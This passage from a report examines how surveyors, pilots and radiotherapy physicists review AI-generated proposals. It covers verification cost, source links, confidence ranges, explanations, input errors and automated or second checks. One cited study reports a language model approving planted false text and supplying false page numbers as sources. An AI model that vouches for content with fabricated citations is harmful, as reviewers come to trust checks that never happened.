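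Alternatives also offer little protection if they all depend on the same mistake. The simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think* listed its four best replacements for an ingredient. When it picked the wrong ingredient to remove, all four were replacements for that ingredient. A takeoff tool that gives low, typical and high prices has the same problem if it calculates all three from a floor area that leaves out the basement.

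To be useful, the alternatives should come from different methods or assumptions. A tool could price a school both from its measured quantities and from the cost per square metre of comparable schools. If the first figure is £6 million and the second is £8 million, the surveyor knows to look for something missing or unusual. For a construction schedule, the software could show the best plan with one crane and the best with two, along with what happens to each if the steel arrives a fortnight late.

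Each extra option takes time to review, so a surveyor with two hours for 400 lines can't consider three versions of every line. Alternatives make more sense for the few choices that affect the whole plan. Flight dispatch software already supports such comparisons. Skywise (2026), which sells this software, describes a tool that shows each route's fuel, distance, cost, time and payload, and shows visually whether it complies with the rules. The company says a trial with the airline Kalitta Air made planning faster and improved routes, but it is describing its own product.

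### Proposing only part of the plan

The sketching version of the pilots' tool was still partly automated. The pilot chose the path, and the computer filled in the altitudes and calculated the fuel and arrival time. This let the pilot focus on the choice that depended most on judgement, while the computer did the calculations he could not have done quickly himself.

However, it also left him to search a very large number of possible routes. One sketcher in Case 3 went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better western route required. Another made six attempts before settling on a plan. A partial proposal therefore works best where a professional can find a good answer without much searching, or where the software can narrow the search without making the choice. Layton and colleagues suggested, for example, that the map could dim every section of route with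 more turbulence than the pilot would accept, and leave him to connect the rest.

Holding back part of an answer can also make it harder to check. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. If a takeoff tool measures the walls and leaves the surveyor to price the labour, she still needs to see which walls it measured and from which drawings, because otherwise she may not notice that it missed a wall and may leave that wall's labour out of her price.

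## What to show beside the proposal

Besides showing the surveyor which walls the tool measured, a designer can show her the assumptions behind a figure, a range around it, a written explanation or the prices of similar buildings. All of this takes time to read, and some of it makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. A reasonable starting principle is that information helps when it makes recognising a wrong proposal less trouble than accepting it, counting the trouble the missed error causes later.

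### What it costs to check a proposal

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a proposal is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this cost, often without noticing, against what they stand to lose by accepting a wrong answer. In a simple version of this idea, a reviewer has reason to check a line when

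v < q·s,

where v is the cost of checking, q is the chance she gives the line of being wrong, and s is what a missed error would cost her. Suppose a missed error would take her an hour to sort out. If a check takes 90 seconds, it is worthwhile only when she puts the chance of an error above 2.5%. If a link to the right part of the drawing cuts the check to 15 seconds, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. As the system improves and errors become rarer, checks therefore have to get cheaper if she is to keep making them. The firm may also lose far more than an hour of her time, so it may want checks that she has little personal reason to make.

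Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on mazes, in five experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, but seeing it made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. A route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no route, even though it contained the same information as the highlighted one.

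In another version, the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Few real tools could offer this, because software that could detect an impossible route would not propose it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) found a similar pattern in 29 comparisons from earlier research on AI explanations. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of the comparisons, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three a confidence score without the explanation worked too. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results, so the true pattern may be less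 clear-cut.

They also describe a limit that matters for planning. A route drawn to one exit shows that someone can reach it, but not that it is the nearest exit. Similarly, software can help a planner see that a construction schedule is workable without helping them see whether a different order of work would finish a month sooner.

### Links from a quantity to the drawing

A source link lets the surveyor click on a quantity and open the drawing at the place where the tool measured it, with the relevant walls or doors highlighted. She can then check the figure without searching the drawing first.

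An experiment with text gives an idea of the benefit. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

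| What people had | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| Written explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximations calculated from the published averages. The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without reducing the detection rate, although people rejected more correct answers. They worked well for single facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article tended to be more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. A total from several drawings is more like a summary than a single fact, so it needs a link to every area that contributes to it.

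People miss certain kinds of error even when they can see the source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, with the table and the rules for reading it on the same screen as the figure. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and 77% of figures that came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to spot. A surveyor knows the rules of measurement and should do better than that, but a link to the source will still help her more when the tool has put a wall on the wrong floor than when it has measured one by the wrong convention.

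A link also shows only what the tool counted. To expose omissions, the tool could shade everything it has measured, so that an unmeasured room stands out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for text. It marked statements in an AI's answer that the source papers did not support, and points in the papers that the answer had left out. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attributed this to limited time, a cluttered screen and the mental effort of the task. They measured how much of the text people changed, but not whether the changes removed errors. The result still suggests that recognising a problem may not be enough if fixing it takes a lot of effort.

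Finally, the link itself can be wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted four random pieces of text in a table of data from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model approved three of them and gave false page numbers as the source of two. A takeoff tool should therefore save the location of each measurement when it takes the measurement, rather than have a language model supply a reference afterwards.

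### Assumptions and exclusions

A note such as "partitions 3.0 m high" or "excludes external drainage" lets the surveyor apply knowledge the tool lacks. If she has visited the building, she can quickly tell whether the height is wrong. With only a total in square metres, she would have to work backwards through the calculation to find the mistake.

None of these experiments tested lists of assumptions separately, but the low detection rate for rule errors in the greenhouse gas experiment suggests that showing general rules at the bottom of the screen is not enough. An assumption that applies to one line should be easier to check.

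Notes on what an estimate leaves out stop being useful if every estimate carries the same page of standard exclusions, and reviewers can ignore even a specific label. A list of exclusions may also look complete when it isn't, because a tool that was never given the basement drawings cannot list the basement as missing.

A language model may also write a plausible assumption that the calculation never used, so the screen should show the value that the calculation did use. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation need not reflect how the system reached its answer as long as it lets a person check the result. This is true of a route through a maze but not of an assumption. If the screen shows the correct height of 3.0 m but the tool calculated with 2.7 m, the surveyor will approve a wrong quantity.

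### Ranges and confidence scores

A tool can show a range, such as 800–880 m², or a confidence score, such as 95%. These are calibrated if, over many cases, about 95% of the lines scored 95% are right and about 80% of the 80% ranges contain the true quantity.

Scores can be calibrated without being useful. If a tool gets 380 of 400 lines right and scores every line 95%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the surveyor can't tell which 20 lines are wrong. Useful scores are also lower for the wrong lines than for the right ones. Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar work, so a firm that tested a tool on offices should not assume that its scores are calibrated for hospitals.

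Ranges for individual lines are hard to combine. Suppose a £1 million estimate has 100 lines of £10,000, each typically out by £1,000. If the errors are independent, many cancel and the total is typically out by £10,000 (√100 × £1,000). If they all result from one wrong drawing scale, the total is out by £100,000. A tool that assumes independence will then give the client much too narrow a range.

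Experiments on showing people the AI's confidence have had mixed results. In research that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review, highlighting based on the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In another experiment, marking uncertain words made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but such measures often took extra time and did not reliably help people tell when to rely on the AI. A high confidence score on a wrong line can also do harm, because it lowers the reviewer's estimate of q and so gives her less reason to check.

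### Uncertainty maps on contours

In radiotherapy, software can show uncertainty as a colour map over the scan. For *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a contouring model, each on a different nine-tenths of the scans from 434 patients. Their map was blue where the versions agreed and moved towards red where they disagreed.

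Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years' experience edited the software's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they edited the same outlines again, this time with the uncertainty map. Three of them were 14–33% faster, saving about one or two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the time taken. In the areas of lowest uncertainty, the oncologists made half as many edits as before.

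Fewer edits are an improvement only if the outline in those areas was right. Rogowski and colleagues did not plant any errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the oncologists skipped unnecessary edits or missed real mistakes. The outlines needed little correction to begin with. The oncologists also always worked with the map second, so practice may explain some of the time saved. They warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area.

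That could be dangerous, because the ten versions can agree and still be wrong. They were trained on scans from largely the same patients at one hospital. If those scans contained no example of an unusual anatomy, all ten could make the same mistake, and the map would be blue there.

Uncertainty maps may also direct attention to places where checking can't settle much. In *Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer*, the software's confidence was high at the centre of the target and lower near its edge. *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation* found the greatest uncertainty at the top and bottom of the breast target, where clinicians also tend to disagree. An oncologist may spend several minutes there choosing between two acceptable outlines.

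A larger test shows how hard it can be to tell whether review adds anything. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) developed chest contouring software with a calibrated uncertainty map and tested it with 17 oncologists (*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*). AI assistance cut contouring time by 75–80%. It raised junior oncologists' average overlap with the reference outlines from 0.861 to 0.925, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The software's unedited outlines scored about the same, so the juniors' editing made no measurable difference on average. They may have changed very little, or their good and bad edits may have cancelled out. The results don't separate the effect of the map from that of the draft outlines.

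### Written explanations

A written explanation is quick to read and can make a wrong answer look well founded. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given an explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, roughly half as many as people given the three paragraphs. Their overall accuracy fell much less, because most answers were right and they rarely rejected a correct one. A firm that measured only speed and overall accuracy might well choose the explanations.

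The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the group with the whole article). But the participants were not experts and could not open the article to check what they had read. The researchers had also told the model to justify the answer it was given. Irons and colleagues suggest that explaining the case both for and against an answer might reduce over-reliance, though probably not remove it.

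Other research supports this. An experiment cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in a fact-checking experiment, people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who said they relied less used the evidence more. This is an association, so the explanations may not have caused the reliance.

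Fok and Weld point out that a system can make a bad decision for a credible reason. Suppose a takeoff tool explains that it priced the blockwork at the regional average for that type of block. The explanation may be true and sound sensible, but it does not help the surveyor notice that the crew will have to carry every block in by hand.

For professionals, a general description of the tool may be more useful than an explanation of each line of the proposal. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can judge a case from the raw data, and care more about how the system works overall. A surveyor who knows that the tool misreads handwritten revisions can check for such revisions on every project.

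### Comparison with past projects

A tool could also show how a quantity compares with those from similar jobs. If a new school has 1.4 m² of plasterboard for each square metre of floor, and four earlier schools had between 2.3 and 2.6, the surveyor should look for missing walls. The comparison takes seconds and can reveal an omission that no link to the drawing would show. It won't reveal a 5% error, since the earlier schools differ from one another by more than that.

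The experimental support is weak. In one comparison that Fok and Weld collected, people who saw the most similar past images beside the AI's answer did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did people who saw a confidence score. Two other tests found no such gain. In one, people saw typical examples of each category, and in the other, they saw how much each feature of an apartment had contributed to its predicted price.

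Past projects can also mislead. If the firm stores its estimates instead of the final quantities, an unnoticed error in one estimate will make the same error look normal in the next. A tool that selects only buildings with prices close to the new figure will make almost any price look reasonable. It should choose projects by size, type and location before it calculates the new figure, and let the surveyor remove any that don't belong.

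### One line of a takeoff

Suppose the takeoff contains the line "plasterboard to partitions, level 2: 840 m²". The tool found 140 m of partition, assumed a height of 3.0 m and doubled the area to cover both sides. The table adds one piece of information at a time.

| What the surveyor sees | Errors it helps her catch |
|---|---|
| 840 m² | A figure out of all proportion to the building, such as 8,400 m² |
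| Plus the measured partitions, highlighted on the drawing with its revision number | A missed or double-counted partition, a wall on the wrong floor, an out-of-date drawing |
| Plus "3.0 m high, one layer each side, doors not deducted" | A wrong height, a missing second layer, the wrong treatment of openings |
| Plus "likely range 800–880 m²" | Few errors directly, though an unusually wide range would be a reason to check the line |

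If the partitions actually run past the ceiling to the concrete floor above and are 3.6 m high, the right quantity is 140 × 3.6 × 2 = 1,008 m², so the proposal is 168 m² short. The number alone looks plausible, and the highlighted walls are the right ones. The stated height reveals the mistake, provided the surveyor knows the real height or looks it up. The range could falsely reassure her, because the tool allowed for uncertainty in the length of the walls but took the height as certain, leaving 1,008 m² far outside the range.

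None of the four versions would reveal a partition on a drawing that nobody uploaded. The extra information also takes time to read. If it adds ten seconds to each of 400 lines, the surveyor needs another 67 minutes. The designer may therefore want to hide some of it until the surveyor opens a line, or show it only for the lines she should check first.

### The effort of correcting an error

Once the surveyor has noticed the wrong height, she has to correct it. This takes a few seconds if she can change 3.0 to 3.6 and the tool recalculates every affected line. But if she has to work out and retype the plasterboard, insulation and paint quantities for each room, she may decide that the original figures are close enough.

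Bengio and colleagues cite the greenhouse gas experiment, which had 2,784 participants, when discussing the effort of correction. Each participant checked ten figures that the researchers had prepared but presented as AI suggestions. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones. The summary by Bengio and colleagues leaves out the second effect. Participants who had to enter a value were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, whether or not the figure was wrong. This lowered two quantities in the break-even condition for review, the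 detection rate and the share of correct items that people spoiled. Where a missed error does far more harm than a spoiled item, as it might with a missing floor or a radiation dose, the lower detection rate outweighs the benefit of spoiling fewer correct items.

The participants were online workers in the US who received £1.95 for the task. They had no licence to lose and no client to answer to, and most of them probably knew little about emissions accounting. A surveyor has a stronger reason to correct an error, but correcting it may take her much more work than typing one number. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, or people may not have known the right answers.

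Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. In a surveying firm, the reviewer could flag a line with one click and a colleague could remeasure it. The firm would then have to make sure no estimate goes out with unresolved flags, which could be difficult just before a bid deadline.

Making every edit effortless would bring back the problem of small changes, which often made sales forecasts less accurate. A takeoff tool could make it easy to flag a line or correct an input such as height, but ask for a short reason when someone overwrites the final quantity.

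## Errors that review of the finished plan does not catch

If a colleague enters a wall height of 3.0 m instead of 3.6 m when setting up the job, the tool measures every wall correctly but applies the wrong height throughout. The figures in the estimate still agree with one another, so a surveyor who starts the review from the finished estimate may never find the mistake, even though correcting it would take seconds once they knew about it.

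### Wrong entries in radiotherapy requests

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers find mistakes of this kind. The study used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software the researchers are developing for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A clinician fills in a request form and uploads a scan, and the software draws the contours and creates the treatment plan.

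The form has fields for a prescription and a margin. The prescription is the radiation dose the target should receive, in grays (Gy). The margin is the width of the safety band the software adds around the target, here a few millimetres. The software then plans the dose for this enlarged target.

The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate cancer patients, half chosen for difficult anatomy. A written standard required 60 Gy to the prostate and a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. For five patients, the researchers deliberately entered 66 Gy, a 3 mm margin in every direction, or both.

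Five medical physicists, whose job includes checking that treatment plans are safe and technically sound, reviewed all 20. They had the written standard but not the request forms, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers in a clinic might look only at the plan. The instructions did not mention that the study was about wrong entries.

Four of the five physicists found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found the wrong prescriptions in the second ten. None flagged a correct prescription. Court and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 80%, which does not clearly follow from these counts. Their list of cases has one wrong prescription in each set of ten, which would make the rate 70% (7 of 10). In their text, the second set has two, which would make it 67% (10 of 15).

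The results for the four wrong margins were much worse. The counts of correct plans below are calculated from each physicist's published specificity, the share of correct plans that the physicist did not flag.

| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged as wrong | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% |
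| D and E | 0 of 4 | None | Never commented on margins |

Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans. Someone who picked 18 plans at random would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time, so A's perfect detection rate is weak evidence of skill. The equivalent figure is 28% for B and 4% for C, and only C's result is hard to attribute to chance. The physicists' experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no apparent difference to who found the wrong margins.

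### Why labels and reference outlines did not help

For the second ten plans, the researchers added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each target outline. This did not improve detection overall. Court and colleagues think the physicists may have overlooked the labels because they did not expect margin information in a name.

The physicists then reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline 5 mm outside the original target. A 3 mm margin should have fallen entirely inside this outline, but specificity still didn't improve. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started flagging them, but only after learning that they were an issue.

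Two of the three physicists who checked margins measured them by hand on the screen, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. The third recreated the margins in the hospital's own planning software. Different programs draw the same margin slightly differently, and Court and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agreement to within 1 mm. The wrong margin was only 1 mm smaller than the right one at the back of the prostate, so a harmless difference between programs could be as large as the error.

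On the request form, the same error was a 3 where the standard specified 4 or 6. Anyone with both documents could have compared the numbers in seconds.

### A good plan for the wrong target

Planners judge a plan partly by the dose that at least 98% of the target receives. For the prostate target, the goal was at least 57 Gy. The plans with wrong margins achieved a median of 59.0 Gy for the undersized target the software used, but only 56.2 Gy for the correct, larger target. Coverage of the seminal vesicles (glands next to the prostate) fell from 46.2 to 43.6 Gy, and coverage of the lymph nodes fell from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy. The goal for both was 44.65 Gy.

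A physicist reviewing the plan saw only the first figure in each pair, so the coverage looked fine. A smaller target probably also makes it easier to spare the bladder and rectum, so the mistake could even make a plan look better than usual. The harm to a patient is less certain, because much of the underdosed tissue is the safety margin, which matters most when the prostate moves.

A wrong prescription is easier to find because the plan shows 66 Gy and the standard is 60 Gy. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) found a similar contrast when eight physicists reviewed six mock treatment charts. They detected 67% of the errors overall and 92% of those in which the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose, but none of them noticed when the chart used the wrong CT scan.

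Automation may make such errors more likely to go unnoticed. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) warn in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* that it can remove a person who would have caught a mistake while doing the work. For example, someone adding the margin by hand might question why it is only 3 mm.

Reviewers also have far more to check than margins. Task Group 275 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine identified 112 high-risk failure modes that the first review of a standard radiotherapy plan should address (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020, *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review*). The group's survey of 1,370 people in the US and Canada found that checks varied between clinics. According to Schofield, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *AAPM task group report 275.S*, respondents who said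 staff could always discuss errors openly were more likely to perform many of the high-risk checks. Court and colleagues report that three in five of their own physicists checked margins, which they consider in line with this survey.

With only five physicists from one hospital, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change their conclusion. Their argument seems fair about the difficulty of measuring margins, since even the physicists who tried raised many false alarms. It is less convincing about how many physicists would check margins, which may depend heavily on a hospital's routine. The experiment also left out reviews by oncologists and by the therapists who deliver the treatment, and either group might have caught some of the errors.

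### The equivalent errors in a cost estimate

An estimate can be complete and consistent, and still answer the wrong question. The table gives four examples.

| Error | Why the estimate looks right | Where the mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input: someone enters a storey height of 2.7 m instead of 3.6 m | Every wall has the same height, and the totals agree | The architect's section drawing |
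| Missing scope: the client adds a car park by email, and nobody tells the tool | Every item in the estimate has a correct price | The client's latest brief |
| Superseded drawing: the tool measures revision C after the architect has issued revision D | Each quantity matches the drawing it links to | The architect's current drawing register |
| Shared wrong assumption: the tool and the surveyor both assume that lorries can unload beside the building | The labour rates are normal for this type of work | A visit to the site |

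The source links and lists of assumptions described earlier help with some of these errors, but only if the surveyor compares them with a document from outside the estimate. If a quantity came from revision C and a later revision changed it, the quantity in the estimate will still match its linked source.

The closest parallels outside radiotherapy come from two experiments. In one, people seldom noticed the greenhouse gas figures that broke a rule. In the other, some pilots accepted the storm route based on an uncertain forecast. Neither experiment tested wrong inputs directly. RICS gives no figure for how often surveyors notice incomplete or inaccurate drawings, so comparing surveyors with Court's physicists is an analogy.

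### Checking the request before the software runs

A firm can move some of the review to an earlier stage, when there is less to check. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York health system where doctors, physicists and planners meet every day to review prescriptions and contours before planning starts. Over two years, the meeting caught 61 of 83 reported cases of a wrong target dose and 30 of 37 wrong preliminary prescriptions. The later physics check caught only 10 of 32 reported errors in beam settings, but it caught 14 of 16 reported cases in which the plan was for the wrong side of the body.

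These figures concern different kinds of error, so they don't prove that earlier review is better. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported, which makes both stages look more effective than they were. Early review does save people from redoing a finished plan.

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested this kind of early check on the Radiation Planning Assistant. Four trainee oncologists compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions and found six of the eight errors (two per trainee). They said the form's condensed list made mistakes easy to overlook. The researchers reorganised it, and five new trainees found all ten errors. A difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the new layout may not explain all of the improvement.

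The same researchers found that reviewers can miss an obvious error or notice it and do nothing. They deleted ten slices from a target contour, leaving a visible gap, and none of the physicists in the final version of the test noticed. In a separate test, a radiation therapist pointed out aloud every error in a set of scans, then became distracted and approved all the scans.

### Which safeguards to try first

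Court and colleagues discussed six measures that might work better than plan review and ranked them by likely effectiveness: default margins, alerts, checklists, automated verification, setting expectations in training, and warnings in the user guide. They did not test any of them. Other researchers have tested some, and their results suggest that automated verification should rank above checklists.

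**Safe defaults.** Filling in the hospital's standard margin automatically is a sensible first choice because nobody can mistype a value they don't have to enter. Court and colleagues are adding such defaults to their software, and they cite FDA guidance that changing a device's design is generally more effective than training or labelling. However, a wrong default will affect every plan, and a correct one will be wrong for an unusual patient if nobody changes it. Defaults suit values that rarely vary, such as a firm's standard waste allowance for plasterboard. Storey height varies too much, so the tool should read it from the drawings or leave the box empty for someone to fill in.

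**Alerts at entry.** When a user changes a default, the software can warn them that reviewers may not catch a mistake later. The user can then correct any mistake before anyone acts on it. In support of alerts, Court and colleagues cite a 2014 simulation by Russ and colleagues in which better-designed alerts reduced prescribing errors. Alerts stay useful only if they are rare, so they suit defaults that users seldom change. They also cannot help when a user keeps a default that should have been changed.

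Software can compare every value that exists in two places, and its accuracy does not decline with fatigue. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that checks more than 50 items in about ten seconds. It found errors in about 37% of 159 plans that physicists had already approved. Many of these errors were probably minor, since the most common was a mismatch between the imaging that the doctor had prescribed and the imaging that staff had scheduled. People still had to judge contour quality and whether the plan reflected the doctor's intention.

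Cleveland Clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning* reports that planning errors fell by 24% in the year after the hospital introduced automated screening and by another 59% the following year. These are the hospital's own figures, based on errors that staff reported, and there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

Another type of automated check flags prescriptions that differ from a hospital's past ones. In *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, Thropp, Hepel and colleagues (2025) tested such software on 240 simulated anomalies and 120 normal records. It flagged 264 records, so at least 24 of the normal records, or 20%, were false alarms. Real prescription errors are much rarer than the anomalies in this test. Thropp and colleagues cite one investigation that found 7 prescription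 problems in 1,262 courses of treatment. At those rates, 1,000 prescriptions would contain about 6 real problems and produce about 200 false alarms. An oncologist who reviewed 20 of the false alarms thought 5 were worth raising anyway, but reviewers would still have many false alarms to check.

A construction firm could start with exact comparisons, such as having a program check each drawing's revision number against the architect's register whenever someone opens the estimate. This check would raise very few false alarms.

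Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, asked eight physicists to review ten automatically generated plans, five of which contained errors. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later they reviewed ten similar plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). Practice may explain some of the improvement, since all the physicists used the checklist in their second review.

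Most of the physicists thought the list was too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and randomly assigned trainees to work with or without it. Those with the list found 70% of errors and those without it found 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some trainees in the checklist group also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The results still favour a short list of the errors that a particular tool tends to produce. A checklist could have prompted physicists D and E to look at the margins, but it would not have made margins easier to measure. "Compare the margin on the request form with the standard" would be a more useful item than "check the margin".

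Training and user guides come last because they depend on people studying and remembering the material. In the checklist experiments, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees went through all the training material, even though they had volunteered for the study. Practising on planted errors may work better than reading warnings. *Task Group No. 394* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues) recommends it because a physicist may check several plans before encountering a serious problem.

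### When a second check is independent enough

Firms often respond to a missed error by adding a second reviewer. The second reviewer's value depends on how many errors she finds that the first one missed, but she may miss the same ones for the same reason.

Reviewers' mistakes can be far from independent. In the experiment by Gopan and colleagues, at least six physicists reviewed each mock chart. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of missing the wrong scan, in line with the overall results, all six would miss it less than once in 700 attempts. All of them did miss it, probably because nothing in the chart made the error easy to see. Another physicist would probably have missed it too.

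Group review also misses errors. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty plans into weekly meetings where doctors reviewed one another's cases. The groups caught 55% of the faulty plans. Thropp and colleagues note that reviewers at such meetings spend an average of 2.7 minutes on each plan and seldom challenge senior doctors.

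Checks that use different information are more promising. In *Quality control quantification*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) found that review by a physicist could detect 63% of reported incidents, while every other individual check could detect fewer than half. A combination of seven checks, including measuring the radiation during treatment and having the therapists pause before starting, could detect 97%. A common pre-treatment test of complex plans added little. It mainly checks whether the machine delivers the plan correctly, so a plan with the wrong margin could pass.

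These percentages measure what the checks could detect, but reviewers catch less in practice. Riegel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicists caught only 38% of the errors that their review could have detected.

A second AI reviewer has the same limits as a second human reviewer. If a firm gives two takeoff tools the same superseded drawings, both can measure them correctly and produce the same wrong quantity. A different tool may help when the first has misread a drawing, although two tools trained on similar drawings may misread it in the same way. To catch a wrong input, the second system needs a separate source, such as the client's brief or the cost per square metre of past projects. Like software that checks a surveyor's draft, it should also produce its own answer before it receives the first one.

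Independent systems can disagree even when neither has made a mistake, so a firm has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating. Suppose two takeoff tools usually differ by about 3% on wall areas because they treat door openings differently. A threshold of 8% would avoid most false alarms and still catch a missing storey, but not a wall height of 2.8 m entered as 2.7 m.

A human reviewer can get some of this independence quickly. Before opening the estimate, a second surveyor could spend 15 minutes with the client's brief and the architect's drawing register, listing what the price should include and which drawing revisions it should use. She would then compare her list with the estimate's headings and drawing references. This could reveal the missing car park or the superseded drawing, though she would probably still need to visit the site to learn that lorries cannot reach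 it.

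## Dividing review time across a construction estimate

Comparing the estimate with the brief and the drawing register takes minutes, but checking every line of a large estimate properly could take days. A reviewer therefore has to decide which lines to check closely, which to skim and which to leave. She should choose based on the cost of each line and where takeoff tools tend to go wrong.

### Where takeoff tools go wrong

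Sadeh, Geloso and Todorov (2026), in *Testing AI Accuracy in Quantity Takeoff*, tested Togal.AI, which detects rooms, walls and symbols on drawings, on a real commercial project, a two-storey university building in New York State. They compared 29 of the tool's quantities with the general contractor's.

| Type of item | Number of items | Togal.AI's difference from the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 10 | None |
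| Doors | 3 | One exact, one 9% low, one 67% high |
| Ceiling finishes | 5 | All low, by 3–11% |
| Floor finishes | 5 | All low, by 1–8% |
| Exterior finishes | 5 | Two low by about 2%, three high by 1–13% |
| Wall base (skirting) | 1 | 79% low |

Sadeh and colleagues conclude that the tool performs best on repetitive elements with clear boundaries and less well on irregular shapes and façades. The window counts support the first part, but the other figures from this building don't support the second, though façades may still be harder to measure. The average difference, whether over or under, was about 7% for ceilings and 4% for exterior finishes. The researchers' statistical test ranked items from most underestimated to most overestimated, so it showed that the direction of the differences varied, not that they were larger for façades.

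The contractor's figures may also have been wrong. They included 12,978 feet of wall base in a 16,000-square-foot building, which would make the average room about 5 feet square. Togal.AI's figure of 2,699 feet is more plausible. Users normally correct the tool's markings before exporting the quantities, so some of the results may already include human corrections.

A larger test comes from a company that sells a takeoff tool. *Handoff-H1* (Chicelli, Alves and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's system with professional estimators and general-purpose AI models on ten sets of house plans containing 1,348 items. A language model scored each takeoff against quantities that estimators and the company's own experts had agreed on.

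| Who did the takeoff | Items found | Found items within 25% of the agreed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 86% | 79% |
| Professional estimators | 66% | 88% |
| Best general-purpose model (Claude Fable 5) | 77% | 53% |

The estimators often missed joists, rafters and beams, and materials shown only in detail drawings, such as reinforcing steel. The company's system found more items but got more of the quantities wrong. By the company's own figures, more than a fifth of the system's matched quantities were off by over 25%. An item with the wrong specification, such as plasterboard of the wrong thickness, counted as missed, so some "missed" items were in the takeoff under another description. The company also built the test and helped set the correct answers, so its system's lead over the estimators needs independent confirmation.

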